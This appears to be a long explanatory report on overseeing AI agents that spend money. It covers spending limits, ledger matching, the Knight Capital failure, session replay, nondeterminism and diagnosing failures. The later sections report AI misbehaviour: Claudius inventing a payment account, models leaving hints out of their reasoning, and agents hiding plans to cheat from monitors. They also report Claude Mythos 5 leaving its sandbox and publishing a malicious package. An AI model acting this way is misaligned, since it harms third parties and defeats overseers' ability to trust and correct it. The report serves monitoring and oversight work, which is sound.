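The bank can also ask the customer to confirm the purchase in a banking app. This works for a purchase that can wait, such as a kettle, but a customer who is asleep might miss a concert ticket that sells out in minutes.

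### Spending rules

Operators can set their own spending rules instead of relying on the bank. The rules run in a program that the agent doesn't control and that every payment must pass through. Caps on what an agent spends on model calls work in much the same way.

A limit on each payment stops a single large mistake. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an AI trading bot sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, and that users are responsible for such mistakes. A limit of $500 per payment would have blocked the transfer.

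But the same limit never stops an agent that makes 200 purchases of $49, which total $9,800. A daily limit of $1,000 stops the agent after its twentieth purchase, at $980, because the next would bring the total to $1,029. The table shows how different rules would affect these purchases if the agent kept trying.

| Rule | Effect on 200 purchases of $49 |
|---|---|
| At most $500 per payment | None: the agent spends $9,800 |
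| At most five payments an hour | The agent spends $245 an hour and finishes in 40 hours |
| At most $1,000 a day | The agent spends $980 a day and finishes on the tenth day |
| At most $2,000 a month | The agent stops for the month after 40 purchases, at $1,960 |
| Approved payees only | None, if the seller is on the list |

The daily limit slows the loss and gives staff time to notice it, but the agent can start again the next morning. An operator could require a person to restart the agent after it reaches a limit. Adding a monthly limit also helps.

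Cumulative limits can fail when several agents share a budget. Suppose the agents have spent $931 of a $1,000 budget, and two of them each ask to spend $49 at the same moment. If the program enforcing the limit checks both requests before recording either, each appears to bring the total to $980, so both go through and the total reaches $1,029. The program should reserve the money before it sends a payment and release it if the payment fails.

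A list of approved payees works well against an attacker who tells the agent to send money to a new account. It works less well for online marketplaces, where one approved payee may represent thousands of sellers. An attacker could also have the agent buy from an approved shop but send the goods to a different address, so the operator may need to approve delivery addresses too.

### Matching the ledger against the trace

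Spending rules cover only the payments that pass through them. To find payments that bypassed the rules, the operator can compare its traces with the ledger, the payment company's record of money moved. Matching each payment by ID and amount finds more errors than comparing only the number of payments. The amounts below are invented.

| In the trace | In the ledger | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
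| $49 | $49 | The records agree |
| $49 | Nothing | The payment failed or is still pending |
| Nothing | $49 | Instrumentation missed the payment, or someone else used the agent's credential |
| $49 | $94 | One system has the wrong amount |
| $49 once | $49 twice | The agent retried after a delay and paid twice |

Operators can prevent most double payments by giving each intended payment a unique code, so that the payment company ignores a repeated request with the same code.

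Some mismatches are harmless. A refund may take days to appear in the ledger, and a currency conversion can change the amount. If the operator sends an alert for every mismatch, staff will soon be flooded with false alarms, as with other checks. The operator can avoid many of these false alarms by waiting until a payment would normally have settled before reporting it missing, but warnings about real problems will also come later.

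The wrong refund for the £240 coffee machine would pass this test, because the trace and the ledger both contain £240. Finding that mistake takes a third record, such as the customer's complaint.

### What Anthropic's shop records revealed

Anthropic ran a small shop in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, to test how well an agent could manage a business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which an agent named Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. The customers were Anthropic employees, and many tried to trick the agent, so the shop's losses are weak evidence of how an agent would do with ordinary shoppers.

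The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. A spending limit might have reduced the loss, but a rule comparing each item's price with its cost would have caught the below-cost pricing. For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Matching sales against incoming payments could reveal this kind of error.

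Neither method would have revealed a missed opportunity. A customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. No money moved, so only the conversation showed the mistake. The agent's own notes were also unreliable, since they described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which used newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock. It had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

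Anthropic also added a manager agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A dashboard that tracked only discounts would have shown only the improvement. The manager denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the two agents shared many weaknesses because they ran on the same underlying model, which is a reason to be cautious about letting one agent approve another's payments.

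In one message, the manager reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000, and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The correct gap was $12,350.80. The $63.55 error did no apparent harm, but it is a good reason to take totals from the ledger instead of an agent's report.

The two agents were also ready to agree on a fixed price of $260 for 400 pounds of onions, until an employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. An ordinary spending limit would not have stopped the deal, because the sum was small and the problem was the type of contract.

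### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading can lose a lot of money very quickly. A software fault on 1 August 2012 cost Knight Capital, a US brokerage, more than $460 million. Its trading program used fixed rules and wasn't an AI agent, but an operator of agents could easily make the same monitoring mistakes.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, gives the details in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

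Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. On the eighth server, which still ran the old code, the setting still switched on Power Peg.

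Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's request. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted the shares without retesting Power Peg, so the function no longer stopped when the request was filled.

The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it had bought, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other stock that it mostly didn't own.

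Starting at about 8:01 am, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails to a group of staff, naming the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on the emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up when the market opened. The positions were in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight's monitoring dashboard did not display the limits, so staff had to remember each one. The dashboard also did not send alerts, and its figures ran late when trading was heavy.

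They then removed the new code, which they thought was at fault, from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no written procedure for responding to such an incident or for deciding when to disconnect from the market.

The SEC pointed out that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Since 212 orders went in and millions came out, even a crude comparison could have stopped the program within seconds.

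Knight had also missed an earlier chance to improve its controls. In October 2011, one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly using test data in live trading. Knight fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its controls would stop mistaken orders from other systems.

### Monitoring rules for automated trading

The US market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) already applied to Knight. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital limits and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them each year. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that its controls met the rule, but their review mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the order program failed.

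The EU's rules are more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade with algorithms. It doesn't cover the shop's refund agent, but most of its requirements have close equivalents for that agent.

| RTS 6 requirement | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Block orders that are too large, too numerous or outside set price ranges | Limit the size and number of refunds |
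| Disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person re-enables it | Halt refunds after 20 in an hour until a manager restarts them |
| Generate real-time alerts within five seconds of an event | Send an alert within five seconds of an unusual refund |
| Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | Cancel every refund that has not gone through |
| Match the firm's trading logs with the records of exchanges and brokers | Match traces with the payment company's ledger |
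| Be able to replay order and transaction data afterwards | Replay the refund sessions |

RTS 6 also requires firms to count every order towards the limits as soon as they send it, which prevents two agents from spending the same remaining budget. Knight did not count outstanding orders towards its position limits.

The trader in charge of an algorithm must watch its trading in real time, and so must a risk team that does not report to that trader. A similar arrangement for agents would have someone other than the developers watch the payments.

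The five-second deadline covers only the alert. RTS 6 requires staff to act "as soon as possible" but sets no deadline for their response. A separate EU regulation for trading venues, available on EUR-Lex, sets a similar limit on the grounds that alerts must be as close to instantaneous as technically possible to be effective. But at its average rate, Knight's program would have made about 7,400 trades in five seconds, and staff would still have needed time to respond. When a program trades this fast, automatic limits have to stop most of the unwanted trades.

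The order-cancelling function, often called a kill switch, can't reverse a completed trade. Cutting off an agent's model output, as OpenAI's Control Room does, wouldn't cancel orders the agent had already sent, so a trading firm needs both controls.

### What regulators have said about AI agents

Financial regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI agents. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerages, added a section on generative AI to its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025). FINRA warned that agents might exceed their authority and that long chains of reasoning could make their results hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions, where to require human oversight and how to restrict what agents can do. It also recommended monitoring prompts and outputs, which may include logging both and recording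 which model version was used.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA's Ruppert later listed the kinds of agent that firms were beginning to explore, including agents that devise trading strategies and carry out the trades, with varying degrees of human oversight. The article created no new requirements.

In February, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published guidance for national supervisors that touches on AI in algorithmic trading. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, firms should guard against small changes that add up to a large, untested change in a model's output, and should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. This may be hard with a language model, because its written reasoning can leave out part of what influenced its decision.

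FINRA became more specific in its next annual report, published on 7 December 2026. It suggested giving agents narrow access and keeping them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). It also suggested detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut agents down. A quarter of its member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, but that figure includes tools other than agents.

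These suggestions conflict with the trading agents that some firms are exploring, and retail investors are getting similar tools. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reported in July that US lawmakers had questioned the SEC about investor protection after the brokerage Robinhood introduced AI trading tools.

The market access rule covers orders that customers place themselves through a broker's market access, and FINRA says its rules and the securities laws apply whatever technology a firm uses. A broker's credit limits should therefore apply whether a person or an agent chose the trade. But those limits mainly protect the broker and the market, and an agent could lose a customer's entire balance without reaching the limits.

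## What can be learned by replaying a session?

Companies that sell monitoring tools use the word "replay" for three things. Viewing means stepping through the record of a session. Re-execution with recorded results runs the agent's program again, using stored answers instead of calling the real model and tools. Restarting from a saved point puts the live model back in the middle of a session and lets it continue, with or without a change. Each needs different data, so an operator has to decide before anything goes wrong which it will want.

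| Kind of replay | What the operator must have stored | Main cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing | The text of each step, or a recording of the screen | Storage and staff time | What the agent read and did |
| Re-execution with recorded results | Every model answer and tool result, matched to its request | Engineering work, but few or no model calls | Whether a change to the agent's code would have stopped a harmful action |
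| Restarting from a saved point | Everything the model had read, its settings, and the state of its files, memory and tools | New model calls for every later step, and safe copies of the tools | What else the agent might have done, and how often |

### Viewing the record

Grafana lets users view agents' conversations, including prompts, tool calls and responses. Someone viewing the kettle session would see the complaint, the two orders and the £240 request together, provided the shop had stored the content. Viewing is safe because it doesn't run the model or move any money, and it is also fairly cheap. Grafana's prices start at $1.50 per 1,000 model answers after the first 30,000 a month. At four answers per session, the shop would pay about $1,750 a month, plus a charge for storing traces.

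Browserbase lets developers replay the sessions of agents that use websites and see the state of the page when something went wrong. A screen recording can show that a pop-up window covered the button the agent was trying to click, while a trace might show only that the click had no effect. But an agent may work from a page's code, which can contain text that never appears on the screen, so a recording alone can miss a hidden instruction.

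A monitor model can also go through a stored session, as when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face intrusion to test its monitors.

### Re-execution with recorded results

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records the input and output every time an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. Recording adds about 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per call. In a full replay, each call returns its saved output, so the agent's code runs again without new model calls.

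A full replay of the kettle session would refund £240 every time, because the model's request comes from the record. To test a fix, the developer has to run some steps live. Suppose the shop adds a rule that a manager must approve refunds above £200. Chronicle could run the new refund code on the recorded £240 request to check that the code stops the payment.

Chawla and Koul tried this on six invented incidents, including one in which an agent mistook the order number for the refund amount. In all six, the old code failed the test and the corrected code passed. Both versions failed a test that used recorded results for every step, because the corrected code never ran. The incidents were only three steps long and used simulated models, so they show that the method works but not how many real faults it would catch.

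The replay tool must also detect when a new run no longer matches the record. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that looks up each stored model answer by a hash of the whole request, so a changed prompt has no match. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that stops with an error as soon as the new run departs from the record. The recorder can't replay a tool result if it stored only a hash of that result, so an operator that stores only hashes to protect customers' privacy can't use this kind of replay.

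*Proof of Execution* (2026) notes that even a perfect match between a replay and its recording shows only that the run is consistent with its recorded conditions, not that the outside world is still the same.

### Restarting from a saved point

LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, saves an agent's state as the agent runs so that developers can return to an earlier step. Claude Code has a similar feature. If no state was saved, a developer can rebuild it by rerunning the session with recorded results up to the chosen step, then switching to the live model and tools.

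Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, used this method on 536 failed sessions in which teams of agents had attempted web tasks. They reran each session three times from the beginning and three times from just before the failure.

| Method | Same failure, per attempt | Same failure in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun | 68% | 41% |
| Restart just before the failure | 81% | 52% |

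The restart helped most when it reused many steps of the session. Its advantage per attempt was about 10 percentage points with two or three reused steps, and 26 points with nine or more. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a manual check suggested that 3% to 7% of its judgements were wrong.

Developers can also change something when they restart a session. When Luan and colleagues restarted sessions at a suspicious step and told the agent what seemed to be wrong, they repaired 20% of the failures in one attempt. Full reruns repaired only 7% in up to three attempts, and some of those repairs were due to luck. For example, one task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agents couldn't find the data, but one rerun guessed 30% from general knowledge and passed.

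### Why a rerun takes a different course

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text. Users can't always choose the temperature, because some models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, ignore the setting, according to OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. Some services accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but Khatchadourian (2026) warns in *Replayable Financial Agents* that a seed doesn't guarantee an exact repeat.

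The model used in the session may also have been retired. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail, so an auditor who asks about a refund two years later may be able to view the session but not restart it with the same model.

Tools and websites change too. In one session that Luan and colleagues restarted, Wikipedia had originally answered the agent's request but returned an error for too many requests on the rerun. Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025), in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, point out that an agent's memory is another source of variation. Many agents save notes and later search for the ones most similar to the current task. The same search may return different notes if the shop's agent has saved thousands more since the kettle session, or nothing if someone has deleted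 them.

### Different answers at temperature zero

A model can give different answers even if all of these things stay the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in the other eight.

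The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The small programs that do the arithmetic on its processors, called kernels, add numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. The model's answer to one customer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. The difference is usually too small to matter, but it can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable.

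Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by writing kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. But the kernels were slower, and in a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Later work has reduced this slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of about 34% with an implementation built on the same kernels in SGLang, a program for running models. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger slowdown in a different test. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's output speed across all 11 fell by 56%. The paper proposes generating text at full speed, then checking it in a fixed way and redoing any part that differs, which slows only the requests that need repeatable answers.

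Two papers from November 2026 report much smaller slowdowns. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of each batch fixed and adds 5% to 7% to the response time. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) fix the settings by which the server chooses its kernels, and report 4% to 17% more time per token. In their tests, existing repeatable modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. They also found that, with ordinary settings, a change in server load alone altered the answers, not only the wording, on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

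Only organisations that run the model themselves can apply these remedies. The serving program vLLM has a batch-invariant mode, but operators must switch it on, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes it as a beta feature. Organisations that rent their model have to wait for the provider to offer such a mode. Even with the mode on, a change of processor or software version can alter the results.

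### How small differences add up

If each step of a replayed session independently has a 99% chance of matching the original, the chance that all n steps match is 0.99ⁿ.

| Steps in the session | Chance that the whole session repeats |
|---|---|
| 7 | 93% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 200 | 13% |

To repeat a 50-step session 95% of the time, each step would have to repeat about 99.9% of the time.

Steps in a real session aren't independent, because an early difference changes what the model reads later. Gond and colleagues compared answers to the same requests on a quiet server and a busy one. The paired answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs soon had little in common after the first difference.

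Some differences between runs are harmless, like the two ways of naming Feynman's birthplace, so an operator has to decide what counts as a repeat. Khatchadourian gave agents invented data problems set in a financial firm and ran each several times. With Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, all three runs reached the same decision in 84% of cases but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%.

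One case concerned a trade with a negative price. All three runs decided to quarantine the record, but only one also called the tool for escalating the problem to a person. An operator who compared only the decisions would have missed this difference.

### Paying the customer twice

If a developer restarts the kettle session and the agent still has the real payment tool, the customer may receive a second refund. The developer has to replace the tool with a stand-in, a program that accepts the same requests but moves no money. Tools that send emails, change orders or delete files need stand-ins too.

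The simplest stand-in returns the recorded answer, here a successful refund of £240. This stops working if the agent correctly asks for £35 in the replay. Khatchadourian recommends deciding in advance how to handle requests that don't match the record. The stand-in could end the run or work out an answer from a copy of the shop's orders. The developer would have to reset that copy before each run, or the order would already show a refund from the previous one.

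The agent might also reach a real service by another route. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them, so it is safer to run the agent in an isolated environment without real payment credentials.

Double payments can also happen outside an investigation, because some frameworks automatically resume an agent from its last saved point after a crash. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an agent built with LangGraph that pays an approved invoice but stops before recording the payment. When it resumes, its saved state still shows the invoice as unpaid, so it pays again. In tests reported in *ACRFence* (2026), all ten runs that restored an agent from a saved point produced a duplicate action, while ten runs without a restore produced none.

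A unique payment code prevents a duplicate payment only if it stays the same after the restart. If the model makes up a new code each time, the payment company will treat the second request as a new payment. The agent's program should create the code before the payment and save it with the agent's state.

### Why ordinary debuggers can promise more

Programmers replayed software long before AI agents existed. *Good to Go* (2026) names two forerunners of agent replay: the debugger rr, and testing tools that record a website's responses and play them back.

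rr records everything that enters a Linux program from outside, such as files, network messages and the time, as well as the order in which parts of the program run. During a replay, it supplies the same inputs at the same moments, and the processor repeats the same instructions. A programmer can study a crash that happens once in 10,000 runs as many times as necessary.

If the shop ran its refund agent under rr, it could replay the agent's own code exactly. rr would record the model's answers as network messages from the provider. It could supply those messages again, but it couldn't repeat the calculations behind them, which ran on the provider's machines alongside other customers' requests. The developer therefore couldn't use the recording to find out how the model would have answered a clearer prompt. They could try the new prompt on the live model, but it isn't guaranteed to give the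 same answer twice.

### How often would it happen again?

An exact replay of the kettle session would show the same wrong refund every time. It couldn't show whether the agent would make that mistake in half of all such sessions or in one in 10,000. The developer can estimate this by resampling, which means restarting the model many times from one point:

1. Choose a point in the session, such as just before the agent asked for the refund.
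2. Restore everything the model had read by then, and replace the tools with stand-ins.
3. Let the agent continue 100 times, with the same settings that it uses for customers.
4. Count the runs in which it refunds the wrong item.

If 12 of the 100 runs go wrong, the estimated rate is 12%, and the true rate is probably between 7% and 20%. If none go wrong, the true rate could be as high as 3%. The developer would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in 1,000. At 4p a session, that would cost the shop at most £120, but the same number of runs could be very expensive for a coding agent that works for hours.

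The number of runs also affects how consistent an agent appears. In an example from Khatchadourian, an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. The chance that k runs all agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three runs but 43% for eight. A fair comparison of two agents therefore needs the same number of runs for each.

The result also depends on where the replay starts. If the model had already written that it would refund the coffee machine, most replays starting after that message would probably repeat the mistake. Starting from the customer's first message would give the model more chances to do something else.

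The estimate also applies only to this session, which the developer chose because it went wrong. Failures vary in how often they recur. Of the failures that Luan and colleagues studied, 41% recurred in all three reruns, compared with the roughly 31% expected if every failure had the same 68% chance of recurring. To estimate how often customers in general get the wrong refund, the shop would have to resample from a random selection of sessions.

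A single success is weak evidence as well. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful sessions three times each, and 39 failed in at least one rerun. If the shop's agent makes its mistake 12% of the time, one rerun has an 88% chance of going well even if nobody has fixed anything. To test new instructions, the developer should run the agent 100 times with the old ones and 100 times with the new ones, then compare how often each set leads to the mistake.

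The developer can also make this comparison after changing what the agent reads, as Anthropic has done to investigate its own models. For example, the developer could swap the two orders in the list. If the rate of wrong refunds then fell from 12% to 1%, the coffee machine's position probably contributed to the mistake.

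## Does a trace show why an agent acted as it did?

The developer has to suspect that the list played a part before thinking to swap the two orders in the kettle session. That is fairly easy in a session of seven steps, but in one of 200 steps, someone has to find where the agent went wrong before working out why, and the explanation the agent wrote at that point may not give the real reason.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

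Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp, and the shop's agent takes 11 steps to handle the request. At step 4, it reads the order record and mistakes the dispatch date for the delivery date. At step 7, it correctly counts 30 days from that date, and at step 9 it confirms the calculation. At step 11, it tells the customer that the return deadline passed two days ago. The customer complains about this refusal, which resulted from the mistake at step 4.

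*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error, and later work has largely kept the definition. A step contains a decisive error if replacing it with a correct step, and continuing correctly from there, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. In the lamp session, that is step 4, even though the agent could still have rescued the session at step 9 by going back to the order record.

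The researchers collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts read the logs and marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. This took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels. The researchers then tested three ways of using a language model to do the same labeling.

| Method | What the model does with the lamp session | How it can go wrong |
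|---|---|---|
| All at once | Reads the whole trace and names a step | It overlooks a detail in a long trace |
| Step by step | Reads from the start and stops at the first step it judges to be wrong | A false alarm at step 2 ends the search before step 4 |
| Binary search | Decides whether the mistake is in steps 1 to 6 or 7 to 11, then keeps halving | It picks the later half, where the refusal is, and can never return to step 4 |

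The step-by-step method works especially poorly in long sessions. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the method would stop too early 14% of the time in the lamp session, but 95% of the time if the mistake were at step 60.

GPT-4o identified the responsible agent most accurately when it read the whole log at once, averaging 53.5%. It identified the exact step most accurately when it went through the log step by step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the shortest logs, which had at most ten steps, reading the whole log at once found the step less often than random guessing. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy in finding the step.

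The methods did better in aggregate. In the one hand-built system tested, all three correctly identified which agent made decisive errors most often. A developer with hundreds of failures could therefore learn which component to fix first, even if most individual diagnoses were wrong.

*TRAIL* (2025) tested models on 148 traces of research and coding agents. People had marked 841 errors in the traces, an average of nearly six each, according to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026). The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

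### Better results in 2026, on short sessions

Those scores are now out of date. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) reran the 2025 methods on the same 184 failures with newer models. With GLM-5.2, binary search found the exact step in 31.5% of cases, while the paper's own method, also called DeFA, found it in 52.7%, the best result of the eight methods compared.

DeFA links each step to the later steps that used its content. In the lamp session, it would connect the date at step 4 to the deadline at step 7 and the refusal at step 11. A model then judges whether the agent could have acted correctly at each suspect step and whether doing so would have prevented the session from failing.

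In one test case, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. Four steps later, another agent misread the table and left that film out of the top ten, so the final count was five instead of six. Like the human annotators, DeFA attributed the error to the misreading, not to the retrieval or the final answer.

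DeFA's advantage nearly disappears when any answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct. By that measure, DeFA succeeded in 71.7% of cases with GLM-5.2, compared with 68.5% for the simpler method of reading everything at once. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the simpler method was ahead, at 72.8% to 69.0%. It may be enough for a developer who is going to read the surrounding steps anyway.

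Longer sessions remain difficult to diagnose. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 steps followed the original mistake. In one, an agent planning a trip took the price of a room for one night as the price for two. A later check corrected another part of the budget but left the lodging total wrong, much as step 9 of the lamp session confirmed the sum without checking the date.

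With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of these failures. The researchers' new method, which checks whether the error was already in the instructions the agent had received, found the step in 24.1%. The five existing methods scored 30% to 36% with the same model on the older set of 184 failures. The two sets also contain different tasks, so length may not explain the whole gap.

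People also find it hard to identify the step that caused a failure. When two annotators labelled the same LongRCA failure, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of the time their answers were more than 20 steps apart. If the annotators worked independently and were equally reliable, each was right at most about 63% of the time, since 0.63² is about 0.40. The final labels should be more accurate, because experts settled the disagreements and dropped 60 unclear or poorly supported cases. Even so, some long failures may have no single step that everyone would call the cause.

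Agreement was much higher in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which includes 400 failures from τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service tasks. The failures averaged 29 steps, and at least two of three annotators agreed in 98% of cases. This standard is easier to meet than agreement between two people, but the result suggests the shop could diagnose most of its own failures by hand. About half of the critical errors conflicted with the task, as the coffee machine refund did. Most of the rest conflicted with something earlier in the session, as the wrong delivery date did.

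### Planted errors are too easy to find

DeFA scored much higher, 80.3%, on 300 failures from a newer collection, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that this collection contains runs that originally succeeded but failed after a single error was inserted into each. The step that caused each failure is therefore known without relying on annotators' opinions.

But a planted error can be detectable from its wording alone. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple classifier that uses only the words in one step at a time, so it could not detect that a date at step 4 contradicts the order record. It still found the faulty step in all 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another agent.

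In the game-playing agent's runs, the written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error, because of how the creators had resumed each run. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The accuracy of GPT-4.1, which had no such training, fell only 4 points from 59%.

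Another collection, AFTraj, mixes planted and natural errors. A word-based classifier found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones. DeFA prompts general models and doesn't train on the benchmark's labels, so it probably relies less on word cues. Still, its 52.7% on natural failures is a better guide for operators than its 80.3% on planted ones.

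Even a correct diagnosis is a hypothesis until the developer has corrected the suspected step and resampled the session from there.

Xu and Gao also measured how much these diagnoses depend on written reasoning. When they removed the game-playing agent's written reasoning from its runs, the accuracy of three general models fell by 42 to 46 points, because the models had been relying heavily on the agent's own account.

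### When the written reasoning leaves something out

An agent's stated reasoning can omit something that influenced its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Someone who read only the reasoning would usually have seen a plausible argument for the hinted answer and no mention of the hint.

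Both models are old, and answering a multiple-choice question takes little planning. An agent that has to plan dozens of actions may need to write down more of its plan. In another 2025 study, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor model caught 95% of two kinds of cheating by a coding agent when it could read the agent's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions.

In 2026, Anthropic found that access to a model's reasoning could help or hinder the same monitor. The offline monitor that missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. The same monitor would probably have missed the harm in an unreleased research model's session if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it.

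Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. After Google accidentally penalized this reasoning during training, a reader would have missed more than a third of the model's shortcuts, up from about a ninth.

If a shortcut still earns a reward for finishing the task, a model gets more reward by using it without mentioning it than by giving it up. Baker and colleagues found the same effect when they deliberately penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat. The model learned to hide the plans and kept cheating.

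Google, OpenAI and Anthropic try not to reward or punish what a model writes in its reasoning, because doing so would give the model an extra incentive to hide things. This means they have to leave alone reasoning that is offensive, wrong or alarming, and the policy still doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is honest.

### The first explanation of the Mythos 5 incident

Anthropic's investigation of Claude Mythos 5 is a detailed example of how a company can check a model's stated reasons. It covers one of Anthropic's own security tests, not a customer's product.

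The model had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. Although its instructions described a simulation without internet access, it reached the real internet at action 30. It had read that a user at the fictional company would regularly install a software package that nobody had registered on PyPI, the public store for Python software. By about action 70, it had decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It spent more than 1,300 further actions on the plan, searching for an email address, a phone number and money to pay for the number, before it succeeded.

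In its reasoning, the agent repeatedly questioned whether its environment was real. At action 81 it wrote that PyPI's defences against bots looked like those of the real internet. At action 82 it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and "not okay", then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it treated them as part of the exercise.

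Anthropic at first accepted this account. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, stated that Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were simulated. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. The explanation was plausible, because the instructions were false and security exercises often include realistic details, but the main evidence for the model's belief was what it had written.

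### Testing whether the belief explained the actions

In its September analysis, Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as real. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

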